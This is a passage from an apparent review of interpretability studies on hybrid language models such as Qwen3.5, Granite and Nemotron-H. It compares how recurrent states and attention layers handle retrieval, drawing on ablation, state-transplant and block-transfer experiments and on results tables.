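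A further test suggests that the states in Qwen3.5-4B keep the topic of a list but not its exact members. The model received a list of related words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and had to answer whether "sleep" had been in it. With only the states, it wrongly answered yes in 87% of cases, compared with 10% for unrelated words. With only the cache, it made neither mistake. In Qwen3.5-27B, however, the states and the cache led to false answers equally often, at 29%, so this contrast does not hold at every size.

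Anyone repeating these experiments also has to check that the software uses the saved state. Many public implementations silently ignore it when the query arrives as a block of several tokens. The state then appears to contribute nothing because the model never received it. Afendulev and colleagues caught this error in one model by comparing its outputs with a saved state and with an empty one. The outputs were identical until the team fed in the query one token at a time.

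### Ablations and longer tasks

*Ablation* studies, which remove a component and measure the loss in performance, had already found a similar division. Kale and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Michalak and Abreu in which switching off attention heads destroyed retrieval and the recurrent layers did not compensate. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Borobia and colleagues as part of the evidence that removing recurrent layers harms general text prediction more than removing attention does.

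Lee and colleagues found both effects in Qwen3.5. The table shows how much the prediction error (negative log-likelihood) rose when they removed each kind of layer:

| Task | Attention removed | Recurrent layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a text | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Predicting the text of books | 1.3 | 3.7 |

Three-quarters of the mixers in Qwen3.5 are recurrent, so removing them takes away much more of the network than removing the softmax layers. This could explain some of the damage to text prediction, but not why removing the softmax layers did more harm on questions.

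Removing a layer also stops it from processing the question itself. To isolate what the model carries over from earlier text, Lee and colleagues blocked one route at a time between a document and the question about it. In the attention-only condition, they reset the recurrent state at the start of the question. In the recurrent-only condition, they prevented the question's tokens from attending to the document. Their documents averaged 84,000 tokens, far longer than the prompts in the other studies.

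Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of the questions correctly with both routes open, 20.2% through attention alone and 5.1% through the recurrent states alone. The recurrent route therefore added 10 percentage points when attention was present, even though it achieved little by itself.

How much the recurrent states contributed depended on the question. Attention alone preserved 63% of the model's accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the document, and 46% when it did not. It preserved 60% on questions that needed one piece of evidence and 50% on those that needed several. So recurrent states matter more when a model has to combine or infer information, and a simple dictionary test would not show this.

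### Recurrent layers build the query

Zeng and colleagues found that recurrent layers help construct the query that a softmax layer needs to look anything up. They gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", followed by a question about one key and the beginning of the answer, so that the correct next token was the value.

They first removed layers from the end of Qwen3.5-9B, much as Bick and colleagues had done with a transformer. Retrieval stayed at chance level until they kept layer 19, a softmax layer they call the *reader*. Knowledge of general facts improved gradually as they kept more layers. With 24 of the 32 layers, the model had 94% of its full above-chance retrieval performance, but only 47% of its performance on knowledge tests.

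The model's recurrent layers come in blocks of three, with a softmax layer after each block. To remove a block, Zeng and colleagues set the outputs of its three mixers to zero and left the feed-forward networks running:

| Block removed | Correct answers | Reader's attention to the correct entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.83 |
| First block in the model | 1% | 0.06 |
| Block just before the reader | 100% | 0.06 |

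For this task, the first block does not need to move any information between tokens, even though these results make it seem essential. When the team replaced it with a fixed linear map applied to each token separately, accuracy was again 100%. However, the replacement raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.6 to 44.7, so accuracy on this task does not capture everything the original block does.

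Without the block before the reader, the reader no longer finds the correct entry and the model's preference for the correct value falls by half. The block seems unnecessary only because later softmax layers recover the answer. Smaller models have less redundancy, and removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in a one-billion-parameter Granite model.

A *transplant* gives clearer evidence. Zeng and colleagues took two prompts with the same dictionary but questions about different keys. At the last token, they replaced the output of the block before the reader with that block's output from the other prompt. The model then answered the other prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the prompt format. Transplanting any other block's output had no effect.

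The block mainly affects the reader's query rather than the keys it searches. When the team computed the query as if the block were missing but kept the original keys, the reader chose the correct entry only about half the time. When they kept the original query and computed the keys as if the block were missing, it chose correctly every time.

The information comes from the block's recurrent state. Zeng and colleagues copied the states of the block's three layers from one prompt to the other just before the last token, and this redirected the answer in 99% of cases. Copying the block's input at the last token had no effect. The two prompts had the same dictionary, so their states differed only because of the question. The experiment therefore shows that the state carries the key the question asks about, but it doesn't show that the model reads the value from the state.

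This fits the findings of Afendulev and colleagues, who discarded the recurrent states from the context but still let the recurrent layers process the query. Those layers could build a new state containing the requested key, which the softmax layers could use to search the cache. Retrieval therefore mostly did not need the old states, even if it did need the recurrent layers.

### Moving a block between architectures

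Zeng and colleagues tested whether query building depends on the details of Gated DeltaNet or Mamba-2. They replaced the blocks that build queries in Granite, which uses Mamba-2, with the corresponding block from Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet. If query building depended on those details, the replacement should not work. The two models represent text differently, so the team fitted linear maps to translate between their residual streams, but they did not change either model's weights.

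The table gives the receiving model's retrieval accuracy in per cent. One control inserted only a linear map, and another inserted the new block with its recurrent mixers switched off:

| Block moved from → to | No block | Linear map only | Mixers off | Complete block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite-1B | 1 | 24 | 28 | 92 |
| Granite-1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30 | 28 | 28 | 95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite-7B | 0 | 14 | 18 | 94 |
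| Granite-7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 35 | 30 | 21 | 46 |

The controls show that the translation maps do not solve the task without the recurrent mixing. In the first three cases, a block with one kind of transition could replace a block with another kind. The delta rule, which distinguishes Gated DeltaNet from Mamba-2, evidently isn't needed to carry a key over the few tokens between the question and the answer.

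The last transfer succeeded only partially, while the intact model reached 75% under the same conditions. In Granite-7B, two blocks with a softmax layer between them share the work, and the team moved the blocks without that layer. This suggests that the unit of computation in Granite-7B includes both kinds of mixer.

Larger models also spread the work over several blocks. In Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters, one block guided three successive readers. In the 27-billion-parameter model, transplanting any single block failed to redirect the answer, so testing blocks one at a time would miss the mechanism. Transplanting five blocks together redirected the answer in 98% of cases. Removing those five blocks left accuracy at 100%, so other parts of the model could still support retrieval.

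### Following a key through a two-step question

In Zeng and colleagues' task, the question contains the key, but Kale and colleagues used questions that require the model to work out the key. Suppose a story says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. To answer "Where is the ball?", the model has to find Alice and then use her name to find the garden.

They built pairs of stories to follow this intermediate key. In the first story, Alice owns the ball and is in the office, a fact on line 14. The second asks about a different object. It places Alice in the garden, Bob in the kitchen on line 14, and Carol in the hall. Kale and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token from the first story into the second, at the input to one layer, and observed which place became more likely:

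- The office means that the copied vector already contained the answer.
- The garden means that it contained the key, Alice, which the remaining layers looked up in the new story.
- The kitchen means that it contained the line number.
- The hall is a baseline, since none of these explanations predicts it.

They repeated this at every layer of twelve models, including ordinary transformers, hybrids that alternate their mixers and hybrids that run them in parallel. In each model, the key had its strongest effect just before one layer containing attention. Across that layer, the key's effect fell and the finished answer's effect rose. At layers with no attention after them, the key had no effect.

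The split between attention and recurrent layers is clearest in Nemotron-H, where only four of the 28 mixers are attention layers but they accounted for 95% of the total rise in the answer's effect. On a version of the task with objects, people and places, their share was 86%. In every hybrid that alternates its mixers, recurrent layers accounted for at most an eighth of the rise on the main tasks.

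Eight heads in Nemotron-H's last attention layer reproduced nearly all of the key's effect, and eight heads in a Granite hybrid reproduced 69% to 75% of it. Similarly, Bick and colleagues found that multiple-choice answers depend on a small number of heads.

The recurrent layers mattered earlier, because they brought the key to those heads. When the team replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers with outputs from a story about Bob, the model's lookup moved partly from Alice's place to Bob's. But the recurrent layers may not have found the key themselves, because in the five hybrids that alternate their mixers, a simple classifier's ability to read the key from the residual stream improved most across an attention layer. To answer a two-step question, a hybrid model therefore seems to use attention to find the key, recurrence to carry it, and attention again to find the answer.

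Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, found that 22 models, all using softmax attention, differed greatly in whether they looked up a fact by the content of its key or by its position. Those that applied rotary position embedding uniformly in every layer relied mainly on position, while those that varied it across layers relied mainly on content. In small models trained for a controlled comparison, removing position embedding from the layers with global attention halved the reliance on position relative to content. If a hybrid and a transformer differ in this way, the cause may therefore be position encoding rather than the recurrent layers.

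### Retrieval after the last attention layer

Some hybrids, such as Qwen3.5, end with a softmax layer, but the ones Kale and colleagues studied have two to eight recurrent layers after their last softmax layer. Anything these recurrent layers retrieve from the context must come from their own states. The team tested this with a story in which Alice is in the garden, Bob in the kitchen and Carol in the hall, and the correct answer is "garden".

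At the last token, they replaced the states of the final recurrent layers with states from one of two other prompts, which differed only in whether Alice or Bob was in the garden. Both prompts asked about an object of Carol's, so copying the answer from either prompt would produce "hall". If the recurrent layers look up Alice in their states, swapping Alice's and Bob's places should make "kitchen" more likely.

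It did so in four of seven hybrids, multiplying the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 1.3 to 2.7. The effect was largest in Nemotron-H, where the odds rose in all 200 stories. Swapping two places irrelevant to the question changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06. When the team rearranged the lines so that key and position predicted different places, the answer followed the key in both models they tested.

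The effect rarely changes the answer, because the last attention layer has usually made the correct place much more likely than the other. If "garden" is 150 times as likely as "kitchen", reducing that ratio by a factor of 2.7 still leaves "garden" about 55 times as likely. When Kale and colleagues removed that layer's contribution at the last token, the share of stories in which the swap made "kitchen" the top answer rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H, 11 points in Granite-4.0-H-Small, and 4.4 and 1.4 points in the other two models.

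The type of state alone does not explain which hybrids do this. RecurrentGemma, which showed no such retrieval, keeps a vector rather than a matrix that a query could search. But Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 have Mamba-2's matrix states and showed none either. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 did, although Nvidia made it by shrinking the 12B model and training the smaller version to imitate the original. Nemotron-H itself showed none when the answers were numbers instead of places.

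### Does a hybrid retrieve from its recurrent state?

Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the recurrent state does not serve as an addressable memory for retrieval. Kale and colleagues conclude that later layers can query it. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Afendulev and colleagues | Kale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Drop the context's KV cache, or combine it with states from another context | Replace the states of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer |
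| Attention to the context | None when only the states remain | Intact in all earlier layers |
| Task | One-step lookup of arbitrary short strings or list items | Two-step question about people and places |
| Measure | Whether the generated answer is correct | How the odds between two answers change |
| Result | At most 2% correct from the states alone | Odds multiplied by 1.3 to 2.7 in four of seven hybrids |

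The difference in measures explains much of the disagreement. A recurrent state can shift the odds by a factor of 2.7 without ever changing the model's top choice, so an accuracy test would show no effect. The mixed-memory test can also miss the state's effect, because the value in the cache may outweigh the one in the state.

The interventions also leave the recurrent layers with different inputs. In Kale and colleagues' experiment, attention had already helped the model identify Alice as the name to look up. Removing the cache would have removed that help as well as the final lookup. Kale and colleagues also found no retrieval when the values were numbers, which suggests that the kind of value matters too, and Afendulev and colleagues used arbitrary strings.

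Kale and colleagues found the effect in four models, none of which were among the nine that Afendulev and colleagues tested, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models. Running both interventions on Nemotron-H, with the same questions about places and the same measure of odds, would separate these explanations. For now, the evidence supports weak retrieval from the state in some hybrids, while exact answers depend on attention.

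The recurrent layers' weakness at exact recall may be partly learned in training. Afendulev and colleagues note that purely recurrent models retain some exact recall, so a recurrent state can support it. In a hybrid, exact recall is easier through attention. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on question answering in the usual way, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 34.6%. Accuracy through attention alone rose from 20.2% to 25.0%, while accuracy through the recurrent states alone stayed at about 5%.

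They then added a second training pass in which attention could not reach the document, so the model had to use its recurrent states. This substantially improved performance when the model relied on the states alone. When it could use both attention and the states, average accuracy was 3.9 percentage points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning in Qwen3.5-4B and 5.2 points higher in a Nemotron-H model, for the same amount of computation. Nearly all of the gain came from longer documents, where it averaged 8.0 points, compared with 0.2 on shorter ones.
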